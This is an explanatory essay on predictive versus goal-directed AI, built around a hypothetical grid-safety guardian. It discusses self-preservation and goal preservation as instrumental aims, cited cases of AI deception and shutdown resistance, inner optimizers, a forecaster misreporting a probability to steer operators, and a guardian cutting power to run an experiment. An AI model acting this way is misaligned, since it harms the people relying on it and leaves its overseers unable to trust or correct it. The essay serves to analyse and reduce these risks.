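# Predicting distant consequences versus optimizing for them in AI design

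## What an AI that only predicts would be asked to do

An AI can use a model of the future for foresight, which means estimating what will follow from an event or action, perhaps decades later. It can also use the model to optimize for consequences, which means choosing its outputs because of the outcomes it expects them to cause. This is also called consequentialist motivation. A weather model forecasts storms and has no preference about whether they come. A chess program also looks ahead, but it does so to pick a winning move.

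The difference between predicting and optimizing matters for proposals to build an AI guardian, a system meant to protect people against catastrophe. A predictor-only guardian would forecast harm and leave all action to people or to other software. It appeals largely because a system without aims has no reason to work against its operators. Researchers disagree about whether a very capable predictor could remain without aims.

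Suppose a continent's grid operators want to hand electricity trading to an AI system. Before signing the contract, they ask a guardian how likely the system is to cause a continent-wide blackout within twenty years. The guardian returns a probability, say 0.3. It doesn't offer advice or a redesign, and it can't stop the contract, so the operators decide what to do.

The question has to cover events that far ahead because the damage may begin at the signing. Over the next decade, utilities might close reserve plants that the new prices have made unprofitable, and the engineers who know how to balance the grid by hand might retire. If a heatwave then exposed a fault in the trading system, nobody could take the system out of service in time to prevent a blackout, which would have been easier to prevent years earlier, when nothing was visibly wrong.

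### The sysop and the nanny

Early proposals for an AI guardian had it do far more than return a number. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that would serve as the underlying operating system for the whole Solar System. People could do as they liked with the matter they owned unless they tried to harm someone with it. A man who tried to turn his share into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get something like a computer's error message.

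Yudkowsky based his case for the Sysop on a long-run forecast. If many AIs each ran a separate community, sooner or later one of them would be an aggressor and overrun everyone without strong defences. If the defences were perfect, a community could torture its own inhabitants and no outsider could intervene. He thought the Sysop was desirable only if its predicted outcome was. He left that choice to a "Friendly" AI, meaning one with reliably benevolent goals, which would both make the forecast and act on it.

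Ten years later the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more limited guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and would have access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would restrain dangerous technologies while people worked out how to reach a good Singularity, the hypothesized upheaval after the arrival of AI well beyond human level. Within 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent successor. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that would delay the Singularity forever.

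Goertzel's argument has five premises. First, nobody can practicably halt technological progress. Second, this progress lets small groups do more and more damage with less skill and money. Third, people are losing the ability to monitor it and prevent disasters. Fourth, an AI nanny is much easier to build than an AI with a predictably high chance of launching a good Singularity. Fifth, permanently holding back technology would be undesirable. Only the third premise calls for foresight, which a forecaster could in principle supply without robots.

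The nanny, however, has a list of preprogrammed goals and selects the actions it calculates will best achieve them. The list includes a strong inhibition against changing the goals and a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out the rest. It also includes an inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance, which requires the nanny to forecast what they would oppose.

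LessWrong's *Nanny AI* records an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that programming a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel had dismissed the stronger claim that a nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI. He argued that an AI that radically rewrites itself must also keep its goals intact as it does so. Even if he is right, the objection could still hold, because a nanny that never rewrites itself needs the right goals from the start, and Goertzel conceded that specifying them precisely is a tough problem with no perfect solution.

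### Why goals are the worry

A nanny AI for the power grid shows where the danger comes from. Suppose its goal is that no continental blackout occurs for twenty years. It can act to prevent a blackout in year twelve only if it is still running then. Even without fear of death or ambition, it therefore has a reason to stay on, whatever the operators have come to think of it. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because if the operators replace that goal in year five, nothing will be working toward the old one in year twelve.

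Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave this argument its standard form. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims make success more likely for many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The first two he discusses are self-preservation and the preservation of one's present goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Together, the theses imply that a clever system need not come to want good things, and that a system with harmless goals may still behave harmfully. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, extend the list of intermediate aims to power-seeking and add that the goals may be wrong from the start. Designers may specify a goal loosely, or a system may learn a goal that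 fits the training examples but later diverges from the intended one.

The convergence has exceptions. Bostrom lists cases in which an agent has reason to change its own goals, for example when partners can inspect them and will only deal with an agent committed to keeping its promises. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning depends on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and asks whether the existing accounts can support that reasoning.

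Goertzel answered an earlier version of this argument, by Stephen Omohundro. He read Omohundro's arguments as mainly evolutionary, applying to an AI that competes for survival with others of similar power, and the nanny would have no such rivals. His answer does not apply to Bostrom's version, which doesn't depend on competition. It requires only that the system have a goal that extends into the future and that somebody might switch it off or alter it, as the nanny's own operators might.

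The concern about agents is no longer only theoretical. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) cite documented cases of deceptive and self-preserving behaviour, including resistance to shutdown. They trace the worry to goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified, which a model may pick up by imitating people or from rewards for the effects of its outputs. These cases don't show how a system would behave if its developers trained it only to forecast.

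Some catastrophes start with actions taken decades before the harm, so preventing them requires looking about that far ahead. The obvious candidates for a guardian are systems built to reach long-range outcomes, and researchers expect such systems to seek power and resist correction. If foresight comes only with the aim of reaching such outcomes, a guardian able to see the blackout coming is itself a hazard. If the two can be separated, the operators can have the forecast without a system that pursues that aim. Bostrom's use of "intelligence" does not settle whether they can be separated, since he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning all at once.

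### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted advanced AI systems into four "castes", and the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15* summarize three of them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, such as keeping the grid stable through the winter, and then waits for another. A sovereign autonomously pursues objectives that may lie far in the future, as the nanny and the Sysop would. The fourth caste is the tool, which Bostrom, quoted in the companion discussion *Superintelligence 16*, defines as a system not designed to show goal-directed behaviour.

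A guardian AI that only predicts is an oracle with a very narrow output. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and they warn that even this presents considerable challenges. Part of the difficulty is that the definition covers only the system's outward behaviour. *Superintelligence 15* points out that an oracle might be a tool with no goals or a rational agent whose only available action is to answer. Either kind could give the grid operators an answer of 0.3, and the operators could not tell from the number which kind they had.

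The notes suggest classifying such systems by how far they act on a set of preferences and how much continuing say people have in what they do. The more people direct a machine, the less it generally has to direct itself. But human direction takes time. If a trading system needs a decision every few seconds, no committee can read a forecast before each one, and a commercial rival that skips the committee will be faster. This creates pressure to connect the forecaster directly to the controls.

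An oracle's safety also depends on its users. One that works as its designers intended can still serve a reckless or malicious owner, which is one reason Bostrom did not rank the castes in a simple order of safety. Asking only for a single probability limits what can go wrong, because operators who receive an answer such as 0.3 still have to think of a response themselves. If they ask for a complete design and build it, the result may have effects that neither they nor the oracle's designers wanted.

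### How a predictor learns and how to score it

To forecast anything, a system needs a world model, which is an internal representation of how things work that lets it compute what would follow from a given event. Developers can improve the model by training on prediction error. They show the system a question whose answer they already know, compare its forecast with the answer, and adjust its internal parameters to shrink the error. After an enormous number of examples, the system's forecasts fit the known answers. Developers cannot train directly on the twenty-year blackout question because the answer won't be known for twenty years, so the guardian has to apply what it learned from questions already settled.

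In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a reward measures how good the result was, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. A power-trading agent trained this way might earn reward for profit or for hours without an outage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, also shapes conversational AI. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that this method rewards outputs for their effect on the raters, and they see this as a pressure toward answers that steer people.

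An ideal forecaster would start with a prior, the probability of a claim before seeing the evidence, and report a Bayesian posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account. Suppose the guardian gives a 10% chance that the trading system's design is fragile and a 90% chance that it is sound. A simulation then produces a near-failure, which happens in 60% of tests of fragile designs and 10% of tests of sound ones. The probability of a fragile design and a near-failure is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the probability of a sound design and a near-failure is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the posterior probability that the design is fragile is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. If a fragile design has a 60% chance of causing a blackout within twenty years and a sound one has a 10% chance, the forecast is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, or 30%. The arithmetic would be the same for a welcome event, such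 as a record harvest. The forecast can still be wrong, because the prior may be poor or the data thin. Scientist AI, the design that Bengio and colleagues propose, is meant to estimate a posterior of this kind.

Developers also need a way to score forecasts so that honesty pays. A proper scoring rule is one under which the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes, provided that the forecast does not affect the outcome. The Brier score is a common example. It is a loss, so lower is better: code the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and take the squared difference between that and the reported probability. When the true chance is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected loss is

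q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

If the true chance is 0.3, a report of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A report of 0.6, perhaps inflated to frighten the operators, has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30. The honest report has the lowest expected loss because the penalty for misreporting, the term (p − q)² on the right-hand side of the formula, is zero only when p equals q. The other term, q(1 − q), is the uncertainty in the event itself, and no report can reduce it as long as q stays fixed.

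### From prediction to steering

However, a guardian's forecast is meant to be used, and using it may well change q. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* describes two dangers of predictors, which later work has divided further: goal-seeking within the system and influence through its predictions. Training for accuracy alone might produce a goal-pursuing process inside the predictor because, as Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness*, answering hard questions already takes powerful optimization. A published forecast can also change the chance of the event it describes, which researchers call performative prediction. For example, operators who read a forecast of 0.3 may keep their reserve plants open. A scoring rule can then give the best score to a forecast that pushes the outcome in a predictable direction. Developers who keep only the predictors whose answers proved useful may unintentionally select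 for influence. Software that ranks or blocks actions according to their forecasts can also pursue an outcome, even when the predictor it uses has no preferences.

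## Foreseeing an outcome and aiming at it

Any of these pressures would move a system from predicting towards optimizing, and checking for that takes exact definitions of both. Let Y be an outcome, such as whether the grid fails this week, and let L(p, Y) be the loss for having reported the probability p when the outcome turns out to be Y. The Brier score is one such loss. A predictor reports

the p that minimizes E[L(p, Y)],

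where E stands for the expected value, and the chance of each outcome stays the same whatever p the predictor reports. An optimizer takes

the a that maximizes E[U(Y) | do(a)],

where a is an action and the utility U(Y) is a number for how good the outcome is.

Both formulas describe a search for a best value, so a predictor also optimizes in the mathematical sense. But a predictor's report affects only its own score, while an optimizer picks its action for the effect on Y.

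The notation do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that somebody sets a by intervening, rather than noticing that a has happened. Suppose that heatwaves hit the grid in 10 of every 100 weeks. The operators run the reserve plants in 9 of those 10 weeks and in 9 of the 90 ordinary ones. Blackouts happen only in heatwaves, with a 10% chance if the reserves are running and a 40% chance if they are idle. Someone who notices the reserves running can infer a 50% chance of a heatwave, so the chance of a blackout that week is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. When the reserves are idle, the chance of a heatwave is only 1 in 82, so the chance of a blackout is 1/82 × 0.4, or about 0.5%.

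Running the reserve plants doesn't cause heatwaves, and it makes blackouts less likely, so the operators shouldn't shut them down on the basis of those two figures. If they ran the plants every week whatever the weather, the chance of a blackout would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% a week, and if they never ran them it would be 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%. The notation do(a) refers to these last two probabilities.

A predictor can supply all four numbers, so a system can foresee the effects of actions without being an optimizer. A guardian that couldn't forecast what would happen if we ran the reserves would be of little use. A system becomes an optimizer when it compares the 1% with the 4%, applies a utility function U that rates blackouts as bad, and runs the reserves for that reason.

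### Changing which outcome counts as good

Based on these definitions, we can test a system's behaviour by keeping its world model fixed, changing which outcome counts as good, and checking whether its output changes. An optimizer that runs the reserves to protect the grid would leave them idle if a saboteur gave it a U on which blackouts are good. The predictor would still answer 1% and 4%, because its formula doesn't include U. The new U has to rank the outcomes differently, since doubling every utility wouldn't change even an optimizer's choice.

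The test also detects bias inside a forecast. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design that LawZero, Bengio's research organization, is building. They contrast a classifier trained in the standard way with one whose designers put double weight on one class of cases, and they count the weighted one as having a preference. Suppose the true chance of a blackout is 0.3. If errors count twice as much when the blackout happens, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46. If errors count twice as much when it doesn't happen, the best forecast is about 0.18. The operators may have good reason to fear a missed warning more than a false alarm, and they can act on that when they decide about the reserves. But if the weighting is inside the forecast, a reader who doesn't know about it will take 0.46 for the chance of a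 blackout.

Foresight and aim can each occur without the other. An astronomer's table can predict eclipses centuries ahead, and its entries would be the same whatever anyone thought of eclipses. A chess engine has both foresight and an aim. If its goal were changed to getting checkmated, it would use the same knowledge of the rules to choose quite different moves.

A thermostat has an aim but no foresight. Turning the dial from 20 degrees to 23 changes its behaviour, so by this test it aims at a temperature. But it has no model of what heating does, so if an electrician connected it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would keep cooling a cold room. The designer supplied the foresight, knowing that a heater warms a room and making the thermostat switch one on when the room is too cold.

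Natural selection has no designer, and nothing in the process represents the next generation. Birds eat the pale moths where tree bark is dark, so the population darkens, and the reverse happens where bark is pale. Selection can fit a species so closely to one food plant that the species dies out with the plant. A change in bark color changes the environment, not the standard for success. Dog breeding shows a change in the standard more clearly, because a breeder can keep the same kennel and switch from breeding the longest-legged puppies to breeding the shortest-legged. A simple rule about which animals to keep will shape the breed even if the breeder never thinks past the current litter.

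The test is easiest to run on software that has a separate line of code for U, which a trained neural network lacks. Testers can give the network different instructions or retrain it with different rewards, but either may change more than the goal, so the result is harder to interpret.

### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

Philosophers drew this distinction long before anyone needed it for machines. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man buys margarine and his list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if the detective's list has butter on it, the mistake is in the list, and the detective can fix it by correcting the list.

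Later philosophers called this difference the direction of fit. A belief should change to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world changes to fit it. A guardian's estimate of 0.3 is like an entry on the detective's list, because it should be corrected if it doesn't match the world. The distinction doesn't depend on conscious thought. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, an article in cognitive science, also applies it to unconscious processes, where belief-like states track what is probable and desire-like states track what is valuable to the agent. Its possible examples of such states include patterns of activity in sensory systems and loss functions in reward systems.

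According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, a belief moves a person to act only when combined with a desire. If someone doesn't care about blackouts, knowing that the reserves cut the weekly risk from 4% to 1% gives them no reason to run the reserves. In the optimizer's formula, the probabilities correspond to beliefs and U corresponds to desire.

Thomas Nagel rejected the theory in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), arguing that recognizing a reason can itself produce the motive to act on it. If he is right, one could worry that a system which fully understood how bad a blackout would be might start trying to prevent it. A system that exactly satisfied the predictor's formula could not act on that motive, because any report other than the true chance has a worse expected score. The worry would have to be about real trained systems, which may satisfy the formula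 only roughly.

### Could a desire be a kind of prediction?

*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* defends the view that a desire may be a prediction of how much reward the organism will receive in the very near future. It quotes and disputes Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who argue that desires can't be in a predictive system because predictions are true or false and desires are neither.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference starts from the idea that a brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and works to reduce the error. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* explains that an organism can either revise the prediction to match what it senses or act to make what it senses match the prediction. On this account, someone reaching for a glass predicts that their hand is at the glass, and their arm moves until the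 prediction is true. The theory treats preferences as prior beliefs about the states the organism will be in. Some of these can change with circumstances, but those tied to survival, such as being fed and safe, are probably hardwired. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* likewise treats goals as prior beliefs about which outcomes a person realistically expects, or hopes, to reach.

If that is right, a predictor looks much harder to distinguish from an optimizer, because prediction error can drive both. According to *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024), an active inference agent plans by assuming that it has achieved its goals and inferring which actions it would most probably have taken.

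The grid figures show how this can work. Suppose a controller initially considers "reserves running" and "reserves idle" equally likely, then assumes that the grid has stayed up for 100 weeks. With the reserves running, the weekly risk of failure is 1%, so the grid survives that long with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366. With them idle, the risk is 4% and the probability is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 0.017. Given that the grid survived, the probability that the reserves were running is 0.366 / (0.366 + 0.017), or 96%, so the controller runs them. An optimizer protecting the grid would do the same, but this controller calculated only conditional probabilities and used no utilities.

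However, the test still detects an aim. If we change the controller's assumed outcome to at least one blackout, idle becomes the more probable setting, at 61%. The output depends on the assumed outcome, which therefore plays the role of U. A predictor could give the same two answers, 96% and 61%, without affecting the plants, whereas the controller uses them to operate the switch.

Critics of active inference doubt that predictions can function as desires in the brain. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* reports the criticism that predictions lack motivational force unless one makes implausible assumptions about how many are hardwired or how specific they are. *Active inference and speech motor control* takes up a related objection from Daniel Yon and colleagues. In active inference, a prediction works as a desire when the brain gives it high precision, or more weight than the sensory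 evidence. Otherwise, evidence that the hand is still at rest would correct the prediction before the arm could move. But the weighting is zero-sum, so a brain that gives the evidence less weight in order to act should be unable to track the hand as it moves, and yet people do correct their movements midway. The scheme also has trouble explaining how a supporter can expect her team to lose but want it to win, since one prediction would have to represent both the expectation and the desire.

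A review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* questions whether active inference can apply to very simple organisms. In the book, Parr and colleagues describe a living thing as having an implicit optimism bias, a belief that the states it prefers are more likely. The reviewer doubts that bacteria have beliefs about likelihood. The reviewer also points out that Parr and colleagues themselves distinguish a descriptive side of inference, where the model accounts for sensations, from a prescriptive side, where the organism brings about the sensations it prefers.

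In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) defends the theory and calls the dichotomy between belief and desire unnecessary. He defines desire as a hierarchy of inferences that begins with how the agent's own feelings are changing and ends with how much confidence to place in particular courses of action.

Designers of predictors don't need to settle this dispute. Even if every desire in a brain is physically a prediction, the brain revises some predictions when evidence contradicts them and keeps others while the organism changes the world to match. The predictions it keeps have a desire's direction of fit. The main lesson for AI is that "minimize prediction error" doesn't fully describe a harmless system. The predictor's formula also requires that the probabilities of outcomes stay the same whatever the predictor reports, and an organism that can act on what it senses doesn't meet that condition.

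Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, applied the theory to large language models. They concluded that the models fitted it except that they lacked a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the effects. They expected that developers might soon close the loop, and listed a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world as one possible result. A language model that can run code and read the output already has such a loop while it is in use. The drive would probably also require a process that adjusts the model to lower its errors on inputs that its own outputs helped to produce.

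### The chess classifier

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues called a chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but not an ordinary classifier. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied that one could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality. Labeling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications" would then turn the classifier into an agent without changing the model itself. More generally, one can describe any language model as merely predicting the next word, so finding a description on which a system isn't an agent proves very little.

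It is just as easy to find a description under which something is an agent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that one may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to a policy of acting purely at random. The relabelling test requires more than a description, because something has to change when the goal does.

What the test finds in the chess case depends on what the classifier's output means. Suppose that for each legal move it gives the chance that White wins if White plays that move and both sides play well afterwards. For three moves it might return 62%, 48% and 35%. A few lines of ordinary code then play the move with the highest number. To make the combined program try to lose, a programmer changes "highest" to "lowest" in that code, and the classifier still returns 62%, 48% and 35%. The aim is in the code that picks the move.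 (To lose efficiently, the program should really ask a different question, about White's chances if White goes on playing badly. A good predictor could answer that as well, and its answer to the original question would still be the same.)

Now suppose the classifier sorts moves into "good" and "bad". Whoever labelled the training examples meant good for winning, so the data already contain a preference. A program designed to lose as efficiently as possible would need new labels and a retrained classifier. This version is closer to the critic's own example. A third developer might adjust the classifier after each game according to whether the program won. Training would then favour any feature of the outputs that led to wins, including features nobody had thought of, such as steering opponents into positions they find confusing. All three versions could recommend the same move on a given turn.

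The aim of a chess program can come from the code that uses the model, from the labels or from the training signal. Some participants in the discussion thought that training settles whether a system is an agent. Others replied that scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model, can add agency, and that even a well-written prompt can. One defender of the paper's approach argued that a dangerous agent becomes more likely as the training signal depends more on outcomes, as those outcomes lie further ahead, and as the loop between the system and the world gets tighter. At one extreme, a system takes many actions a second and is trained on a company's share price over years. At the other, the training score depends directly on the output and not on anything the output causes. The defender accepted that somebody could still get an agent at the safer end, for instance by training a model to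 copy an agent's outputs.

The same defender distinguished the two kinds of output by what they depend on. An agent selects outputs to cause an outcome even when people try to prevent it, so its outputs must depend on how people will respond. An oracle's answer depends on a standard such as truth, and is the same whatever people plan to do with it. If the grid operators promise to ignore every warning below 0.5, a system that aims to keep the reserves open has a reason to report 0.51, while an honest predictor still reports 0.3. The argument does not cover forecasts that alter the event they describe, because the honest answer then also depends on how people respond.

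### Three pillars of agency

LawZero's researchers locate agency by dividing it into parts. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues built on earlier frameworks by David Krueger and Max Tegmark to name three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Fornasiere and colleagues contrast a scale, which can only display weights, with a language model with internet access, which can send emails and execute code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal, which the relabelling test is meant to detect. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge, reason with it and use it efficiently.

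On this scheme, the change from "classifications" to "moves" reflects a real change in the system. Connecting the outputs to a board gives the system affordances, and the code that plays the highest-rated move gives it a goal. The classifier still supplies the same intelligence, so the critic can be right that the model didn't change, but the agency belongs to the whole system.

Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and no goals. Its inference component, which answers questions, only computes probabilities, and the 2025 paper argues that it has no freedom to choose them. Its training objective has a single best solution, and at that optimum each question has one correct probability, so the system can't select an answer for its effects. The critic on LessWrong doubted this because several world models might fit the data equally well and give different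 but internally consistent answers. A superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing that it had a choice. Fornasiere and colleagues would have the system average over the rival theories instead of picking one. Where it must choose between several consistent predictions, they suggest a rule that ignores the consequences, such as taking the prediction that commits it to least about the future. Their reply applies to the ideal design, and a network that only approximates the average could still be biased toward some answers.

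Claims about the pillars have also become more cautious. The 2025 paper held that danger requires all three, so eliminating any one would be enough to mitigate most loss-of-control risks. A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that removing one "substantially reduces" the associated risks. The weaker claim fits better with treating each pillar as a matter of degree, and it partly answers the critic's complaint that the paper drew too sharp a line. But it leaves the grid operators without a threshold, since nobody has worked out how much goal-directedness is tolerable in a system of a given intelligence that can reach a given number of switches.

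Users can make a predictor part of an agent even if its designers removed its goals. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out each answer with outside software, and feeds the new observations back in. This is the chess program on a larger scale. A grid company could build such an agent by accident if it asked every few minutes what a trader determined to avoid blackouts would do next, then placed the trades. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees concern goals arising inside the predictor and do not rule out its use as part of an agent. They want any agency a system needs to be written in explicit code that people can audit. An aim in code is easier to find and change than one spread through a network's weights, but staying running would still help the combined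 system pursue that aim over years, as it would any other agent.

### Agents need world models, but the converse does not follow

Aiming at outcomes can require foresight. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also showed how to recover the model from the agent's choice of actions.

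An example illustrates the proof. Suppose an old reserve plant starts 70% of the time when someone presses its start button. An agent must press the button 100 times and choose between two goals, getting at most k successful starts or getting more than k. It signals its choice with its first action, for example by turning left for "at most k" and right for "more than k". A competent agent chooses the goal that is more likely to succeed, so it turns right when k is 50, turns left when k is 90, and switches near 70. An outsider who knew nothing about the plant could infer from that switching point that the probability of starting is about 0.7. By repeating this for every action in every situation, the outsider could reconstruct the agent's whole environment.

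The theorem has strict conditions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. There must be at least two actions. The agent's behaviour is deterministic, and it has to handle every goal made up of as many as n steps in sequence, including either-or combinations of such sequences. A number δ measures how far it may fall short: on each goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the true probability of some transition is t, the recovered estimate is wrong by at most

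√(2t(1 − t) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For t = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and about 0.007 at 10,001 steps. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a better model.

Richens and colleagues also ran the procedure on agents that broke the conditions. They built a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell as the agents managed longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would give. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the conditions, extending the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments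 they can only partly observe. An agent that randomizes must still learn its environment. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must favour the likelier of the two goals once that goal's chance passes about 56%. The resulting estimate of the world is less exact than one from a deterministic agent.

A grid still fails the conditions over twenty years, because its probabilities change as engineers retire and demand grows. The guarantee is also weakest for rare events. If the true chance of a transition is 0.001, the error bound for 101 steps and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times that chance. A very capable agent could therefore have a poor model of the unlikely failures that a guardian is meant to forecast. This matters because Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents and using them for safety.

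The theorem does not cover agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that when goals must come true immediately after the first action, even perfect performance reveals nothing about the environment's probabilities. This is consistent with the thermostat, which regulates a room without predicting anything. It also bears on the good regulator theorem of 1970. According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must behave deterministically. This is much weaker than the claim people often cite it to prove, that anything able to control a system must be a model of it.

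The proof doesn't support the converse, that anything with a good enough world model must be an agent. A world model gives the probability of each next state for each action, but it doesn't rank the states. Richens and colleagues describe planning as working out what to do from a world model and a goal. Their theorem shows how to derive the model from an agent's goals and what it does. Neither a goal nor a course of action can be derived from the model alone, which is why the operators and the saboteur could both use the same 1% and 4%.

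A predictor must model agents as well as power plants and weather. To forecast a blackout that the trading system would cause, the guardian may have to predict what that system would plan and whom it would deceive. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues distinguish honestly predicting what such an agent would do from being one, and the theorem is compatible with that distinction.

Still, someone who has the guardian's model needs to add only a goal and a search method to turn it into an optimizer. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough to work out good behaviour for any well-defined objective, with no further data from the environment. And although a model and a goal are logically distinct, training may not keep them separate.

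## Whether strong prediction needs goal pursuit inside the predictor

If nobody read a predictor's forecasts, it could not steer anything through them. There are several arguments that it would still optimize internally if it predicted well enough. These arguments are based on its limited computing time, how training finds solutions, the hypotheses it has to consider, and the agents it has to model.

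### Choosing what to calculate

No machine can calculate everything that bears on a twenty-year forecast, so the forecast's accuracy depends on which calculations the machine runs. A good predictor will run the ones it estimates will improve the forecast most. This selection fits the optimizer's formula, with calculations as the actions and accuracy as the utility.

The guardian's forecast of 0.3 was based on a 40% chance that the trading system's design is fragile, and its expected Brier loss was 0.21. If a long simulation could settle whether the design is fragile, the guardian would then report 0.6 for a fragile design or 0.1 for a sound one, and its expected loss would fall to 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.15. If the same computing time could instead settle whether demand will grow quickly, the forecast would move only to 0.32 or 0.28, with equal chances, and the expected loss would fall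 by just 0.0004. A guardian with time for only one of the two should simulate the design, so finding out whether it is fragile has become a subgoal.

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, describes a predictor that models the whole world coarsely, zooms in on whatever matters most to the question, and then zooms in again on the important parts of that. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, similarly expect a language model to simulate the surroundings of a text's author in some detail and distant events only roughly, because extra detail brings diminishing returns.

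A strong predictor does optimize something. The guardian searches for the calculations that do the most for accuracy, and running them doesn't affect the grid. If a saboteur decided that blackouts were good, the guardian would still simulate the design, because that calculation would still help accuracy most. In their 2023 paper, Hubinger and colleagues assume that a predictor is "myopic", meaning it makes each output the best prediction it can and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. They imagine that such a system would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

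Whether the search stays inside the calculation depends on what the guardian can do. It should stay there if the guardian has fixed time and memory, works from stored data and judges each calculation only by what it adds to the current answer. If the guardian can ask for more servers, optimizing for accuracy starts to favour whatever persuades people to provide them.

The boundary between predicting and optimizing no longer holds when the guardian gathers its own data. Reading an old maintenance log changes almost nothing, but the quickest way to learn whether the trading system is fragile might be to cut a major power line during a heatwave and watch what happens. If that settled the question, it would improve the forecast as much as the simulation would, and the Brier score would not penalize the guardian for leaving people without power. Somebody would have to add a penalty for that harm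 to the objective or approve each test.

A predictor that was banned from running experiments would lose some accuracy, because records alone often fit several causal explanations. Without the weather data, nobody could tell from the grid's records whether running the reserve plants causes blackouts, though running them in randomly chosen weeks would soon settle it. A predictor can infer some causes without experiments by assuming that causes come before effects and by learning from what people have written about causes. The operators could also run the experiments and give the predictor the results.

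### Optimizers that training finds

Training finds the procedure a modern predictor uses, and developers may not know what that procedure is. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that is itself an optimizer, here called an inner optimizer. By the paper's definition, an optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Since the definition depends on internal structure, behaviour alone can't show whether a network meets it.

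Their argument begins with the claim that search generalizes better than a stock of fixed responses, because a network that searches can work out a response to a case that never came up in training. A search procedure may also be simpler than the behaviour it produces, and training tends to favour simple solutions. A program that can solve any maze, for example, may be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Finally, a network that predicts people by modelling how they plan might reuse the same machinery to do its own planning.

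The last premise is that nobody specifies the inner optimizer's objective. Training keeps whatever objective did well on the training examples. If all the doors in those examples are red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to look for red things.

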